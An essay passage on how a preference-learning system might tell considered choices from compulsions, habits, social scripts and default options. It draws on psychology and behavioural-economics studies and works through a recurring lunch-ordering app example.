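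Compulsions are harder to recognise because they can look like determined pursuit of a goal. Someone who feels compelled to wash their hands may look for another sink when the first is broken, give up part of their lunch break to wash, and do the same the next day. An observer who relied on equifinality, effort and consistency would conclude that they value washing highly. In one sense they do have a goal, perhaps to relieve anxiety or prevent some imagined harm, but many people with compulsions regard them as excessive and want to be free of them.

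One clue is whether the behaviour continues after it succeeds. An employee who resends an order because the payment failed is retrying, and will normally stop once it goes through. If they then reopen the confirmation page 15 times, they are repeating a check that has already worked. That checking may still be sensible if the app lost an order last week. The learner could send a clear receipt and see whether the checking stops. If it doesn't, then instead of treating the checking as a preference and showing more confirmation pages, the learner should ask, at a calm moment, whether the employee wants help to check less.

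## Habits: whether behaviour changes when its outcome loses value

An employee who orders soup out of habit taps the intended button and gets the dish they expected, so they have no mistake to correct. The habit becomes visible only when something changes, such as the soup recipe getting worse. An employee who thinks about lunch each day will switch to the sandwich, while one who orders out of habit may keep ordering soup.

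### Stored values and plans

*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways of choosing an action. A planner uses a model of what each action leads to, so an employee who has heard that the soup is now watery can work out that the sandwich is the better choice without trying either. Someone acting on habit relies instead on a cached value, a stored average of how rewarding the action has been. Looking up this value is quick and takes little effort, but it changes only when the person takes the action again and experiences the result.

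For example, say the old soup was worth 8 to the employee, the new soup is worth 3 and the sandwich is worth 5. After each bowl, the stored value of soup moves a tenth of the way towards what the employee has just experienced. After *n* bowls of the new soup, it is

V = 3 + 5 × 0.9ⁿ

V, the stored value of the soup, first drops below 5 after nine bowls. An employee who always orders whichever meal has the higher stored value will eat nine bowls of soup that they like less than the sandwich, whereas a planner who has heard about the recipe will eat none. A value learner that treats every order as a considered choice will count all nine as evidence that the employee prefers soup.

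Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, argue that habits may not store values. In their model, a habit gets stronger whenever a person repeats an action in the same situation, whatever the result. They simulated an agent choosing between two actions, one of which was rewarded half the time and the other never. After 1,000 rounds, the reward rates swapped. The agent's planning system soon learned which action was now better, but its habit kept favouring the old one long after the swap. If people work like this, someone who repeatedly eats a soup they dislike will strengthen the habit of eating it.

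### Adams's rats

A devaluation test makes an outcome less valuable and checks whether the behaviour that produces it declines. In the classic version, which Adams published in 1982, rats learned to press a lever for food. Adams then removed the lever and paired the food with illness. When the rats could press the lever again, those with moderate training pressed it less, but those with extensive training did not.

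The lever delivers no food during the final stage of a devaluation test. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains that this prevents further learning. If pressing still brought food, a rat that began the session pressing purely out of habit might stop after a few disgusting mouthfuls, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it had been planning. In the lunch app, soup arrives after every order, so the employee's first few orders after the change are the most informative.

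De Wit and colleagues also point out that the test does not show whether a subject persists because its habit is strong or because its planning is weak. A value learner can often ignore the difference, since in either case the behaviour is a poor guide to what the outcome is worth now.

### The test in people

Researchers have struggled to produce the same shift in people. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for snacks and then let them eat their fill of one snack. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack, while those who had trained for one day cut back. In five experiments, two of them modelled on Tricomi's, de Wit and colleagues tried to create habits through long training and failed every time. In the last one, the three-day group had pressed about 11,400 times on average and the one-day group about 2,100, but both groups cut back on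 the unwanted snack by a similar amount.

One explanation is that people override their habits when they have time to think. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, describe a 2019 experiment by Hardwick and colleagues that supports this. Participants learned to match four signals to four responses, practising for either one session or four days. The experimenters then changed the correct response for two signals. People with more practice gave the old response more often, but only when they had very little time to prepare.

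Putting people under time pressure does not fix the devaluation test, however. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* compares both kinds of task. When people had to replace a learned response with a new one, they made fewer habitual responses the longer they had to prepare. When an outcome had lost its value, extra time did not reduce habitual responses. In the other standard test, an action comes to prevent the reward it used to produce. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) found that this test did not detect habits either, in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*.

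*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a recent successful attempt, which used a mobile game that people played in daily life. Longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation, as it had with the rats. But the most engaged players were more likely to keep adjusting their behaviour to an outcome's value, even though they had trained more and earned more rewards. So a learner can't judge how habitual someone has become from the number of past orders alone.

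People may also persist because they still want the outcome. In two attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment, most participants kept pressing for the snack they had just eaten, even after one day of training. The researchers concluded that the task creates habits very quickly. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. In their similar experiment with money, 107 students earned gold bars and diamonds until they saw a message that gold would now cost them money. About two-thirds clearly stopped pursuing gold, and most of the others cut back somewhat. More practice made students less likely to persist. Of the 52 who trained for three days, 40 clearly stopped pursuing gold, compared with 31 of the 55 who trained for one day.

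Those who persisted tended to rate gold as more pleasant than the others did, which suggests that some had misunderstood the message. However, these ratings correlated only modestly with the change in behaviour (0.32), and more weakly in the two earlier data sets (0.20 and 0.28). Misunderstanding therefore probably explains only part of the persistence.

### Stale popcorn

Habits built up over years may be easier to detect than any a laboratory can create in three days. In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) gave 98 cinema visitors each a box of popcorn that was either an hour or a week old, then weighed what was left after 15 minutes of trailers. Among people who rarely ate popcorn at the cinema, the share of the box eaten was 30 percentage points lower when the popcorn was stale. Those with a strong popcorn habit ate about 63% of the box either way, even though they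 disliked the stale popcorn as much as everyone else.

Another 60 people ate the same popcorn in a meeting room while watching music videos. There, even those with a strong cinema habit ate 23 points less of the stale popcorn. In a second experiment, 89 cinema visitors had to eat with either their usual hand or the other one. Using the other hand made the habitual eaters more sensitive to staleness, though the evidence for this was weaker. An unfamiliar place or movement seems able to interrupt a habit and let people act on what they like.

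Neal and colleagues did not create these habits, so regular popcorn eaters may differ from other people in ways besides habit. The claim that they ate equal amounts of fresh and stale popcorn is also uncertain, because they ate about 10 points less of the stale popcorn and the data are compatible with a drop of more than 20. Still, this experiment resembles the lunch app more than any of the laboratory tasks do, because people were eating familiar food in a familiar place.

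### How well observers recognise habit

A learner might copy the way people recognise habits in one another, but this would help only if people do it well. Gershman and colleagues tested this by showing 264 adults a map on which someone took the shortest route home from work, either twice or eight times. A new shortcut then opened. After two trips, 94% of participants predicted that the traveller would take it, and after eight trips, 86% did. In an earlier study with virtual mazes, most people who had repeated a route nine times overlooked half of the shortcuts that opened afterwards. The tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that observers underestimate habit.

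Even the small shift from 94% to 86% may not reflect beliefs about habit, because someone who takes a route eight times may simply like it. When participants learned that the traveller had stayed on the old route, 43% of those who had seen two trips and 57% of those who had seen eight explained this with words such as "habit", "routine" or "usual". People seem more likely to think of habit when they have odd behaviour to explain.

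In the next experiment, 51 people read that a commuter called Bob might have formed a habit and estimated how likely he was to miss the shortcut after anywhere from five to 100 days. Their estimates rose from about 30% after five days but levelled off at around 50%. When Gershman and colleagues removed all mention of habit and asked 33 other people the same question, the number of days made no reliable difference to the estimates. People evidently know that repetition builds habits but often don't apply this knowledge without a reminder.

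Participants used habit to predict and explain how a man would turn a doorknob. In the story, he starts a new job and learns that his office door will jam if he turns the knob anticlockwise. Participants predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely the wrong way) to 100 (definitely the right way). The average was 83 if his knobs at home turned clockwise and 41 if they turned anticlockwise. When he jammed the door after years of turning knobs anticlockwise at home, 32 of 41 people chose habit as the explanation, and only one thought he had meant to trap his colleague inside.

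Two further versions added cues about his state of mind. If his knobs at home turned the wrong way, the average prediction was 33 when he was late and acted at once, but 64 when he had plenty of time and hesitated first. If his habit matched the safe direction, hesitation made no difference. In the last version, he was either focused or thinking hard about a meeting with his boss. Participants thought he was more likely to turn the knob the wrong way when he was distracted, especially if he had the wrong habit.

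Gershman and colleagues think people probably attribute behaviour to habit too rarely, though they call their evidence circumstantial. The doorknob results show that the bias isn't universal. Observers noticed habit in a single quick movement but mostly missed it in a journey home, perhaps because they assume people plan journeys. They might well see ordering lunch as a decision too, in which case a learner trained on their judgements would treat too many habitual soup orders as choices.

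### Repetition, speed and mental load as cues

A value learner could use the same cues, but each has problems. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form a new habit, ranging from 18 to 254. If the employee began ordering soup this month, 20 lunches may be too few for a habit. Having a choice may slow habit formation further. Rats that could choose between two responses during training still adjusted their behaviour to the outcome's value, even after extensive practice.

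Speed is ambiguous evidence of habit because people also decide quickly when they are sure of what they want. An employee who loves soup and one who has stopped thinking about lunch may both tap the button within a second. A fast tap may also follow a decision made earlier. Rebar and colleagues distinguish habits that trigger an action from habits that help a person carry it out smoothly. In their study, habit triggered two-thirds of behaviours and helped people carry out 88%. The employee may weigh up lunch on the train, settle on soup and then tap through three familiar screens without looking, but the app would record only the fast taps.

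Mental load affects how much habit and planning each contribute. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, simulate people who weigh the two against each other:

U = w·Q + (1 − w)·H

The simulated person takes the action with the highest U = *w*Q + (1 − *w*)H, where Q is how well the action serves the person's present goal, H is the strength of the habit, and *w* is the weight on planning. Q and H are both between 0 and 1. Suppose an employee is choosing between soup, with a Q of 0.3 and an H of 0.9, and a sandwich, with a Q of 0.8 and an H of 0. On a quiet day, when *w* is 0.7, soup scores 0.48 and the sandwich 0.56, so the employee orders the sandwich. On a busy day, when *w* is 0.4, soup scores 0.66 and the sandwich 0.32, so the employee orders soup. The employee's preference is the same on both days, but the choice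 on the quiet day depends more on planning, so the learner should trust it more.

Bao and colleagues assume that stress, tiredness and mental load all make people rely more on habit. Gershman and colleagues cite evidence that people under mental load, who had to hold information in mind, relied more on past rewards and less on planning. The case for stress is weaker. *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control* describes an experiment in which acute stress did not shift people towards habit. A learner could give less weight to orders placed during back-to-back meetings, but it shouldn't discount someone's choices just because they seem stressed.

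### What people report about their own habits

Asking the employee whether they order soup out of habit would be simpler but may be unreliable, because people often overlook their habits. Mazar and Wood (2022) showed this in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*. They studied 809 adults who had a chance to help someone and 112 students who reported on their coffee drinking. Habit predicted behaviour at least as well as inner states such as mood did, but people mostly attributed their behaviour to inner states. Offering a reward for accuracy did not remove this error, and people also made it when explaining others' behaviour.

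An employee who says "I fancied something warm" may therefore be giving a reason that had little effect on their order. They can probably still judge the soup, just as the habitual popcorn eaters gave the stale popcorn poor ratings even though they ate it. After lunch, the app would learn more by asking how the soup was than by asking why they ordered it.

### Running the test in the lunch app

To find out whether an employee has a habit, the company can use changes to the soup that happen anyway, such as a new supplier, and ask the employee to rate the soup before and after. It shouldn't spoil anyone's soup to run the test.

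| What the employee does | What the learner knows | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to the sandwich | They had read about the new recipe | They had been choosing soup for its taste |
| Keeps ordering soup | They have neither heard about the change nor tasted the new soup | Unclear, because they have had no reason to switch |
| Keeps ordering soup | They rate the new soup as highly as the old | They still like it |
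| Keeps ordering soup | They rate the new soup well below the sandwich | Habit, or a reason other than taste |

An employee who doesn't know the soup has changed will keep ordering it even if they plan every lunch. But a large notice above the soup button at noon could spoil the test by making a habitual employee stop and think, as eating with the wrong hand did in the cinema. It would be better to tell them at another time, such as in a morning message that they acknowledge, and leave the ordering screen unchanged. Once the employee has eaten and rated the new soup, not knowing about the change can no longer explain their orders.

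The learner then needs to observe several orders. If the employee now values the sandwich at one unit more than the soup, someone who chose afresh each day with β = 1 would order soup five times in a row only about once in 700 attempts. If the employee does so, habit is a strong candidate, but there may be other explanations, such as the manager also ordering soup or the sandwich taking longer to arrive. An employee who ordered soup only once a month before the change can't show much of a decline. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same problem in their data. The usual scoring method labelled some people who had stopped pressing for gold as insensitive to the outcome, because they had pressed so little beforehand that the drop was tiny.

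Adding a better dish can also test for habit, as the new shortcut did in Gershman and colleagues' map. If a ramen the employee once praised is added to the menu and they keep tapping soup, habit may be the reason. However, this test requires knowing that the employee would prefer ramen to soup, which is the kind of preference the learner is meant to infer. The employee may also not have noticed the new dish. A drop in their rating of the soup is usually easier to interpret.

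### A habit as dated evidence

If the test does reveal a habit, the learner could delete the habitual orders, but habits usually grow out of earlier choices that did express a preference. The employee probably began ordering soup because they liked it, and the habit preserves that judgement. Gershman and colleagues note that habits tend to lead to the most rewarding behaviour as long as the person has enough experience and circumstances stay the same. In an office where the menu never changes, the habitual order and the planned one may well be identical.

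Rebar and colleagues' data support this. Besides the 46% of behaviours that were both habitual and intended, 17% were habitual but not intended and 30% were intended but not habitual, according to the news site Silicon Canals. That leaves about 7% that were neither. So about 73% of habitual behaviours were intended, compared with about 81% of the others. If a learner deleted every habitual act, the acts it kept would be only slightly more likely to be intended. But these figures are self-reported, and people may describe an act as intended because they have just done it.

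Even a habit that is no longer useful can reflect a goal that the person still has. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) discuss a professor who heads for the office door he has used for years, although he knows that it is closed for renovation. When he reaches it, he walks round to another entrance. His habit determined which door he tried first, but he wanted to get to his office all along. *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits*, a reply to Wood and colleagues, argues that they dismissed goal-directed explanations of habitual behaviour too easily. If that is right, a value learner has even less reason to disregard such behaviour as evidence of preference.

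Miller and colleagues' model implies that repetition alone can create a habit. An employee might have ordered soup all winter because the sandwiches always sold out by noon, then kept ordering it once there were enough sandwiches. That habit never reflected a preference for soup over sandwiches. The learner should therefore look at how the habit began and what else the employee could have ordered then.

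How much the learner loses by deleting habitual orders depends on whether its data include the choices that came before them. Suppose an employee thought about lunch for the first 40 days, choosing soup 32 times and the sandwich eight times, and then ordered soup out of habit 160 times in a row. With β = 1, counting all 200 orders gives a utility gap of ln 24, or about 3.2, while deleting the habitual orders gives ln 4, or about 1.4. Deletion works well here because the 160 orders mostly repeat a decision the learner has already counted.

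Suppose the app arrived after the habit had formed, so the learner sees only the 19 soups and one sandwich. If the soups were all habitual and the sandwich was a considered choice, deleting the habitual choices leaves only the sandwich, and the learner will infer that the employee prefers sandwiches. If the learner instead discounts the soups, counting all 19 as three considered choices, the gap is ln 3, or about 1.1, still in favour of soup. The number three is arbitrary, and the learner would have to estimate the right discount from people whose habits it had watched from the beginning.

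When a value learner discounts a habit as evidence, it should also record when the habit formed. If the recipe for an employee's usual lunch has changed since then, a sandwich they recently chose after some thought may better predict what they would like tomorrow. For a preference that rarely changes, such as taking coffee without milk, a ten-year-old habit may still be excellent evidence.

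## Social scripts: how observers notice that someone is acting automatically

Every afternoon the lunch app asks "How was your lunch?", and the employee types "Great, thanks!" They typed it even on the day the soup arrived cold. The reply may be a habit by now, but it is also part of a script, because politeness calls for it. Unlike a habit, a script can guide someone the first time they are in a situation, such as a new cashier on their first morning, because they have learned from other people what to say.

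Roger Schank and Robert Abelson brought scripts into artificial intelligence research in 1977. People use scripts to anticipate one another. A diner expects the waiter to bring a menu and later a bill, and doesn't wonder why the waiter wants to bring them.

Ullman and Bass argue in *The Detection of Automatic Behavior in Other People* (2024) that a barista who asks whether a customer wants milk is only following a script, with no goal or belief behind the question for an observer to recover. If they are right, inverse reinforcement learning would still fit a reward function to the question, and the learner would wrongly infer that the barista wants to know how the customer takes their coffee.

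### How often people notice scripts, and how well they agree

Ullman and Bass first asked how common this impression is. They explained the difference between acting automatically and reflectively to 2,962 American adults, then asked in what share of the past week's interactions the other person had seemed to act automatically. The average was about 45%, but the answers clustered around 30% and 70%. Age, sex, education, income and profession did not explain which cluster people fell into. Of roughly 1,500 examples, at least 35% came from customer service. Others were more personal, such as a husband murmuring agreement while reading his phone. Because these figures rely on memory and people forget dull exchanges, the true share could well be higher.

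The second study tested whether people form the same impression of the same behaviour. Ullman and Bass showed 1,566 people short YouTube clips of someone speaking, drawn from a set of 90 that ranged from advertisements and news to cooking videos and acting. Each viewer rated one quality, such as how automatic or how likable the speaker seemed. The researchers repeatedly split the viewers into random halves and compared the two halves' average rating of each clip. For automaticity, the correlation was 0.94. Viewers took about 5.6 seconds after a clip ended to rate automaticity, much the same as for the other qualities, though some may have decided while still watching.

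The figure of 0.94 is for average ratings, and individual viewers agree much less. About 100 people rated each clip for automaticity, so each half averaged about 50 ratings, which cancels out most personal differences. After the standard correction for averaging, the estimated correlation between two individual viewers is only about 0.23. A company that paid onlookers to label scripted behaviour would therefore need many labels for each act.

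Even fifty labels would not guarantee a correct answer. Neither study measured whether the person was really acting automatically, so the viewers may have agreed on a mistake. A good actor can make a memorised line sound spontaneous to everyone. The viewers may also have been judging the type of video rather than the person's behaviour. They rated advertisements as the most automatic and video blogs among the least, but a blogger who seems to be chatting may be repeating lines from earlier takes.

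To test observers' accuracy, experimenters would need to know how the behaviour came about. In *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, Bigelow and Ullman (2025) showed 598 people pairs of maze-solving agents whose programs were known, and found that participants judged the programs as well as the performance. But the participants could read the programs, so the experiment shows that people care how an agent decides, not whether they can tell by watching.

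### Repetition, inattention and fluency

Bass, Espinoza and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Without Thinking*, looked for the cues that make someone seem to be acting automatically, using videos of a teacher commenting on students' projects. In the first experiment, 60 people watched her visit three groups. The actors wore masks, so the researchers could dub different comments over the same footage. She seemed most automatic when she gave all three groups the same comment, and least automatic when she gave each group a different one.

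However, people can have a good reason to repeat themselves. In a later experiment, some viewers learned that the teacher had been ill and that a substitute had explained the project badly to the whole class. When they rewatched her making the identical comments, they rated her as less automatic than a control group did. Likewise, an employee who writes "less salt, please" to the kitchen every day may be repeating the phrase out of habit, or may be writing it because the soup is too salty every day.

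The evidence for the other cues is weaker. When one teacher waited until a student was ready to listen and another spoke without looking up, 92 of 153 people judged the second to be more automatic. People also look away to think, so a learner that relied on eye contact would mistake some of the most careful answers for automatic ones. Fluency made little difference. When one teacher spoke smoothly and another stumbled over words, 85 of 150 people judged the smooth one to be more automatic, which could easily be chance, although the average rating leaned slightly that way. Viewers also thought the smooth speaker was the better teacher. Ullman and Bass point out that a trained actor can rehearse an "um", and someone may speak without one because they know the subject.

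A value learner needs these cues less if it can see whether the behaviour changes with circumstances. Suppose the employee writes "Great, thanks!" after 95% of good lunches and 90% of bad ones. Each "Great, thanks!" then favours a good lunch by a factor of only 1.06. Departures from the script are more informative. The employee omits the phrase after 5% of good lunches and 10% of bad ones, so its absence favours a bad lunch by a factor of two.

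This complicates the advice to ask people how the soup was instead of why they ordered it, because they may give a stock reply. The app could instead ask whether today's soup was better or worse than last week's sandwich, a question that has no standard polite answer.

### Is there a goal behind the script?

Psychologists have proposed several accounts of what observers do when they recognise a script. Ullman and Bass think it most likely that people have a separate mental faculty for recognising scripts. On this account, the observer first judges whether someone is acting automatically and, if so, does not consider their goals. That might explain why people call others "robotic" or "not really there". Ullman and Bass acknowledge that their data do not show which account is correct.

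On a more conservative view, scripts are constraints on ordinary planning. Someone who turns a tool anticlockwise because that is how people use it still wants to use the tool. Similarly, the barista may ask about milk because they want to do the job well. Ullman and Bass reply that the explanation doesn't need this extra mental state, and that the customer is unlikely to be thinking about the barista's intentions.

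The second half of that reply is plausible, but it is about the customer. Customers can get their coffee without knowing whether the barista cares about the job, but a value learner that works for the barista needs to know. It would be wrong to infer that the barista has no goal because nobody in the queue thinks about what it might be.

In a third account, *The Institutional Stance*, Jara-Ettinger and Dunham (2025) argue that people have two intuitive theories of behaviour. One uses mental states to explain what individuals do freely, and the other uses roles and their rules to explain constrained behaviour. Ullman and Bass consider this idea separate from theirs. A bank, for example, may prescribe what its clerks should want and believe at work, in which case an observer still has mental states to infer.

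Reading experiments give the role account some support. In *Roles guide rapid inferences about agent knowledge and behavior*, Baker, Dunham and Jara-Ettinger found that people form expectations as they read about what a mechanic will do or a doctor will know. Silicon Canals describes a further experiment that the same three researchers published in August 2026. In one of its stories, a postal truck blocks someone's car, and that person ends up complaining to a different postal worker from the one at the start. Across three such stories, 300 people read the closing words in about 1.35 seconds when one worker had replaced another, and in 1.33 seconds when the driver dealt with the same customer throughout. They took 1.57 seconds when one customer had replaced another. The researchers had not decided in advance how to treat very slow readings in this experiment, and a key result in a companion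 experiment depended on that choice.

Readers apparently treat postal workers as interchangeable. This suggests that a value learner could usefully check whether anyone else in the same role would have done the same thing. If almost every cashier in the chain says "How are you?", the words are about equally probable from a cashier who is curious and one who is not, so by Bayes' rule hearing them barely changes the learner's estimate of whether this cashier is curious.

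*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) implements the idea of a separate faculty in software. A language model writes many short programs that could have produced the behaviour observed so far, such as "patrol the grid clockwise". The system then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the programs that best predict the actions. When ten people acted out scripts in a simple grid game, the system predicted their next moves about as accurately as 25 human observers did. The players were following instructions, so this does not show how much of ordinary life is scripted. Even with those instructions, programs with a strict sequence of states fitted their play less well than looser code.

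Jha and colleagues predict only what people will do, which is a limitation if the aim is to learn what they want. Suppose an employee orders soup on 19 days and a sandwich on one. The program "order soup", with a 5% allowance for error, gives soup a probability of 0.95 each day and the sandwich 0.05. The Boltzmann model with a utility gap of about 2.9 gives the same probabilities. The record is therefore equally likely under both explanations, though only the second implies that the employee prefers soup.

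### Which level of a scripted act shows a preference

A learner that excluded scripted acts would be right not to treat a cashier's "How are you?" as evidence of curiosity, since most cashiers would be taken aback by a long answer. But the learner would have to recognise the script, and scripts vary between countries. Ullman and Bass mention a German colleague who was astonished that American shop staff don't actually want to know how he is.

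But the cashier also applied for the job, turns up for work and keeps to the script. Each of these actions may express a preference, depending on what else the cashier could have done.

| What the cashier does | The alternative | What it may show |
|---|---|---|
| Says "How are you?" because the shop requires it | A reprimand | That they would rather avoid trouble |
| Says it with no manager in earshot | Scanning in silence | That they like to be polite, or find the phrase easier than silence |
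| Stays in the job | The other jobs open to them, or none | That the pay and conditions beat those alternatives |
| Asks a regular customer how her operation went | The usual phrase | That they want to know |

The learner should infer preferences from choices where the person had a real alternative. If the shop is the only employer in town, staying there shows little more than a preference for having a job. Choosing to fall back on a script can also be informative, because Bass and colleagues suggest that people weigh the effort of thinking against how much they care about the other person. A nurse who uses the same comforting phrase with every patient may not care much, or may be tired at the end of a 12-hour shift.

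Baker, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *People use mixed strategies to make efficient but structured inferences about agents in roles*, describe the difficulty formally. In their model a worker's reward for a task has two parts:

R = R(personal) + R(role)

The worker's reward for a task has two parts. The first is how much the worker likes the task itself. The second is an extra reward for doing what the role requires, and it is zero for tasks outside the role. Any single choice of a role task could come from either part or both.

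One study showed people a freelance worker who chose between two tasks four times. Two of the four possible tasks were paid work. In the second experiment, 50 people rated how much the worker liked each task and cared about the job. The sets of choices were picked so that different methods of inferring this would give different answers. A simple count of how often the worker chose each task matched people's ratings almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.95), while the study's full model hardly matched them (0.16). People made some allowance for the role, since among tasks with equal counts they tended to rate the paid ones as less liked. Still, a learner trained on such judgements would mostly be counting, and might wrongly infer that cashiers love scanning groceries because they do it often.

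The employee who eats with a manager presents the same problem. Let *g* be how much more the employee likes soup than the sandwich, and *s* how much they value ordering the same thing as the manager. With β = 1, the odds of the employee ordering soup are exp(*g* + *s*) when the manager has soup and exp(*g* − *s*) when the manager has the sandwich. If the manager always has soup, and the employee orders soup 19 times and the sandwich once, these choices let us estimate only *g* + *s*, which is about 2.9.

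Now suppose the manager has the sandwich for the next 20 days, and the employee has soup on five of them. Then *g* + *s* is ln 19, or 2.94, and *g* − *s* is −ln 3, or −1.10. Adding the two equations gives *g* = 0.92, and subtracting them gives *s* = 2.02. The employee likes soup better, but matching the manager affects the choice about twice as much. A value learner that excluded all the scripted lunches would have learned neither fact.

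The learner still doesn't know whether *s* is a preference at all. It could look at days when the employee has heard what the manager is having but orders from their own desk, where the manager won't see the order. If the copying stops, the employee was doing it for social reasons. If it continues, they may trust the manager's judgement of the menu, or they may be copying without thinking.

Many scripts also leave some choices open. The coffee-shop script has the barista ask about milk and the customer answer, but it doesn't determine the answer, so "oat, please" is good evidence of what the customer wants. Similarly, an employee ordering lunch may follow the same routine of greeting, ordering and thanking every day but still choose the dish. A learner that ignored the whole exchange because it sounded rehearsed would miss the preference expressed in the order.

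People sometimes give a scripted reply to a question that calls for a decision. For example, a home assistant might overhear one partner ask, "Shall we book the cabin for August?" and the other, looking at a phone, say "Mm-hm". The reply may show only that the second partner wants to keep reading. Before paying a deposit, the assistant should ask that partner which week they would like, because another "mm-hm" would not answer the question.

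## Defaults: whether the choice survives a change of preset option

Unlike someone who murmurs "mm-hm", an employee who leaves a preset soup order in place may have done nothing at all. Research on how infants and animals interpret movements therefore offers little help with defaults. The useful tools come from economists, many of whom encountered the problem in pension plans.

### How much a default changes

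In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a large American health care and insurance company that changed its pension plan in April 1998. Until then, new employees joined the plan only if they signed up. Afterwards, the company enrolled them unless they opted out. This raised participation among new employees by 48 percentage points, according to a later summary by Choi, Laibson and colleagues. Many of those enrolled automatically also kept the preset contribution of 3% of salary and the preset fund, a combination that few earlier employees had picked. The company added 50 cents to every dollar an employee paid in, up to 6% of salary, so anyone who stayed at 3% missed out on employer contributions worth another 1.5% of salary.

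A learner that treated these outcomes as preferences would infer that people who joined the company in March cared much less about pensions than people who joined in April.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 data sets covering 73,675 people. In studies with a yes-or-no choice, presetting an option raised the share of people who chose it by 27 percentage points on average. But the effect varied greatly. Ten of the 58 results showed no reliable effect, and in two the preset made people less likely to choose the option.

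Researchers dispute how far to trust such averages. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed studies of nudges (changes to how a choice is presented, including defaults) and estimated that the corrected average effect was close to zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects to treating that average as the main finding, and the blog Data Colada argues that averages over such different studies are meaningless. Jachimowicz and colleagues, who looked only at defaults, found no sign that publication bias had inflated their figure. Either way, the average would be a poor guide to one lunch app, whose designers can measure the effect of their own presets.

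*The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) found that the default had a large advantage when people decided quickly and little or none when they took longer. Over years, people may also undo a default's effect through their own decisions. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases in contributions, or both. Estimates based on the first year put the resulting increase in retirement saving at 2.6% of income, but the full estimate was only 0.6%. The difference arose partly because employees changed jobs and cashed out their savings, and partly because employees who had not been automatically enrolled raised their contributions faster and closed much of the gap with those who had. In a wider set of 21 plans, only 43% of employees accepted the first automatic increase. What someone contributes after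 five years is therefore better evidence of what they want than their enrolment status in the first month.

### Rankings that no preset reverses

A preset option is one kind of frame, a feature of how a choice is presented that should not matter to the chooser. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose counting a ranking only where a person's choices do not conflict across frames. Roughly, soup ranks above a sandwich if the employee never chooses the sandwich when soup is available, whichever is preset. If the employee orders whatever the app has preset, the two dishes stay unranked.

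The resulting rankings never contain a cycle, such as soup above curry, curry above a sandwich and the sandwich above soup. An assistant that followed them therefore could not lead someone through a series of supposed improvements back to where they started. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other rule yields more rankings without sometimes overruling a choice the person made. They treat the choices themselves as guidance, so they need not assume that those choices come from a rational chooser with settled preferences.

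The word "never" makes the rule very strict. An employee who orders 19 soups and one sandwich gets no ranking at all, even if the sandwich was a slip. Bernheim and Rangel see two problems with going by the majority instead. There are many ways to count how often a choice occurs, and a rare frame may be the one in which people decide best. For example, if the app presets soup on 19 days and nothing on the twentieth, the twentieth may be the only day on which the employee read the menu.

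The learner also can't settle a conflict just by asking the employee which of their choices should count. The answer is itself a choice made under a particular framing, so somebody would still have to decide why it should override the others.

Bernheim and Rangel prefer to drop choices that people made while misunderstanding their options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left, step into the road and are hit by a car from the right. Nobody concludes that these visitors wanted to be hit, because they evidently had not noticed the traffic. A simple test of what the person knew can provide evidence of a misunderstanding. With the lunch app, the employee might be unable to say at 12:05 what they ordered at noon. Dropping an order for that reason can remove a conflict and so reveal a ranking.

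The learner must have grounds for dropping an order that concern how the employee perceived or understood the options. If it could also drop orders it disapproved of, it could delete every order for cake and report that the employee prefers fruit.

### What consistent choosers want

Comparing choices across frames is easy when the same person chooses under several presets. But most employees meet the enrolment form once, under whichever rule applies when they join. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-preference analysis with framing effects*, show what an analyst can learn from such data on four assumptions:

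1. The preset doesn't change what people want. The season would fail this test as a frame, because someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer may simply want different things.
2. The people who face one preset are like the people who face the other, as they would be if the company assigned presets at random.
3. Anyone who would make the same choice under both presets prefers what they choose.
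4. Nobody acts against a preset only because it is the preset.

Suppose 40% of employees enrol when they have to opt in, and 90% are enrolled when they have to opt out. Those who signed up acted against the preset. By the fourth assumption, they would also have stayed in the plan if the company had enrolled them. Likewise, the 10% who opted out would not have signed up. Because the two sets of employees are alike, these shares apply to the whole workforce, and everyone else must follow the preset:

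| Employees who | When they must opt in | When they must opt out | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always enrol | Enrolled | Enrolled | 40% |
| Never enrol | Not enrolled | Not enrolled | 10% |
| Follow the preset | Not enrolled | Enrolled | 50% |

Half the employees choose consistently. By the third assumption their choices reveal what they prefer, so the share of them who want to enrol is

40 / (40 + 10) = 80%

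The other half would keep whichever option was preset, so their choices don't reveal what they want. The data therefore show only that between 40% of all employees (if none of this half wants a pension) and 90% (if all of them do) want one.

The fourth assumption can fail. Defaults work less well on people who distrust whoever set them, according to a study that Jachimowicz and colleagues cite. An employee who suspects the kitchen of presetting whatever it needs to get rid of may avoid the preset dish. In the pension example, as many as 10% of employees could choose against the preset. If 10% did, 30% would always enrol, nobody would always refuse and 60% would follow the preset, which produces the same enrolment rates of 40% and 90%. All the consistent choosers would then want to enrol, so 80% becomes the lowest possible figure for them. For all employees, the range widens to 30%–100%.

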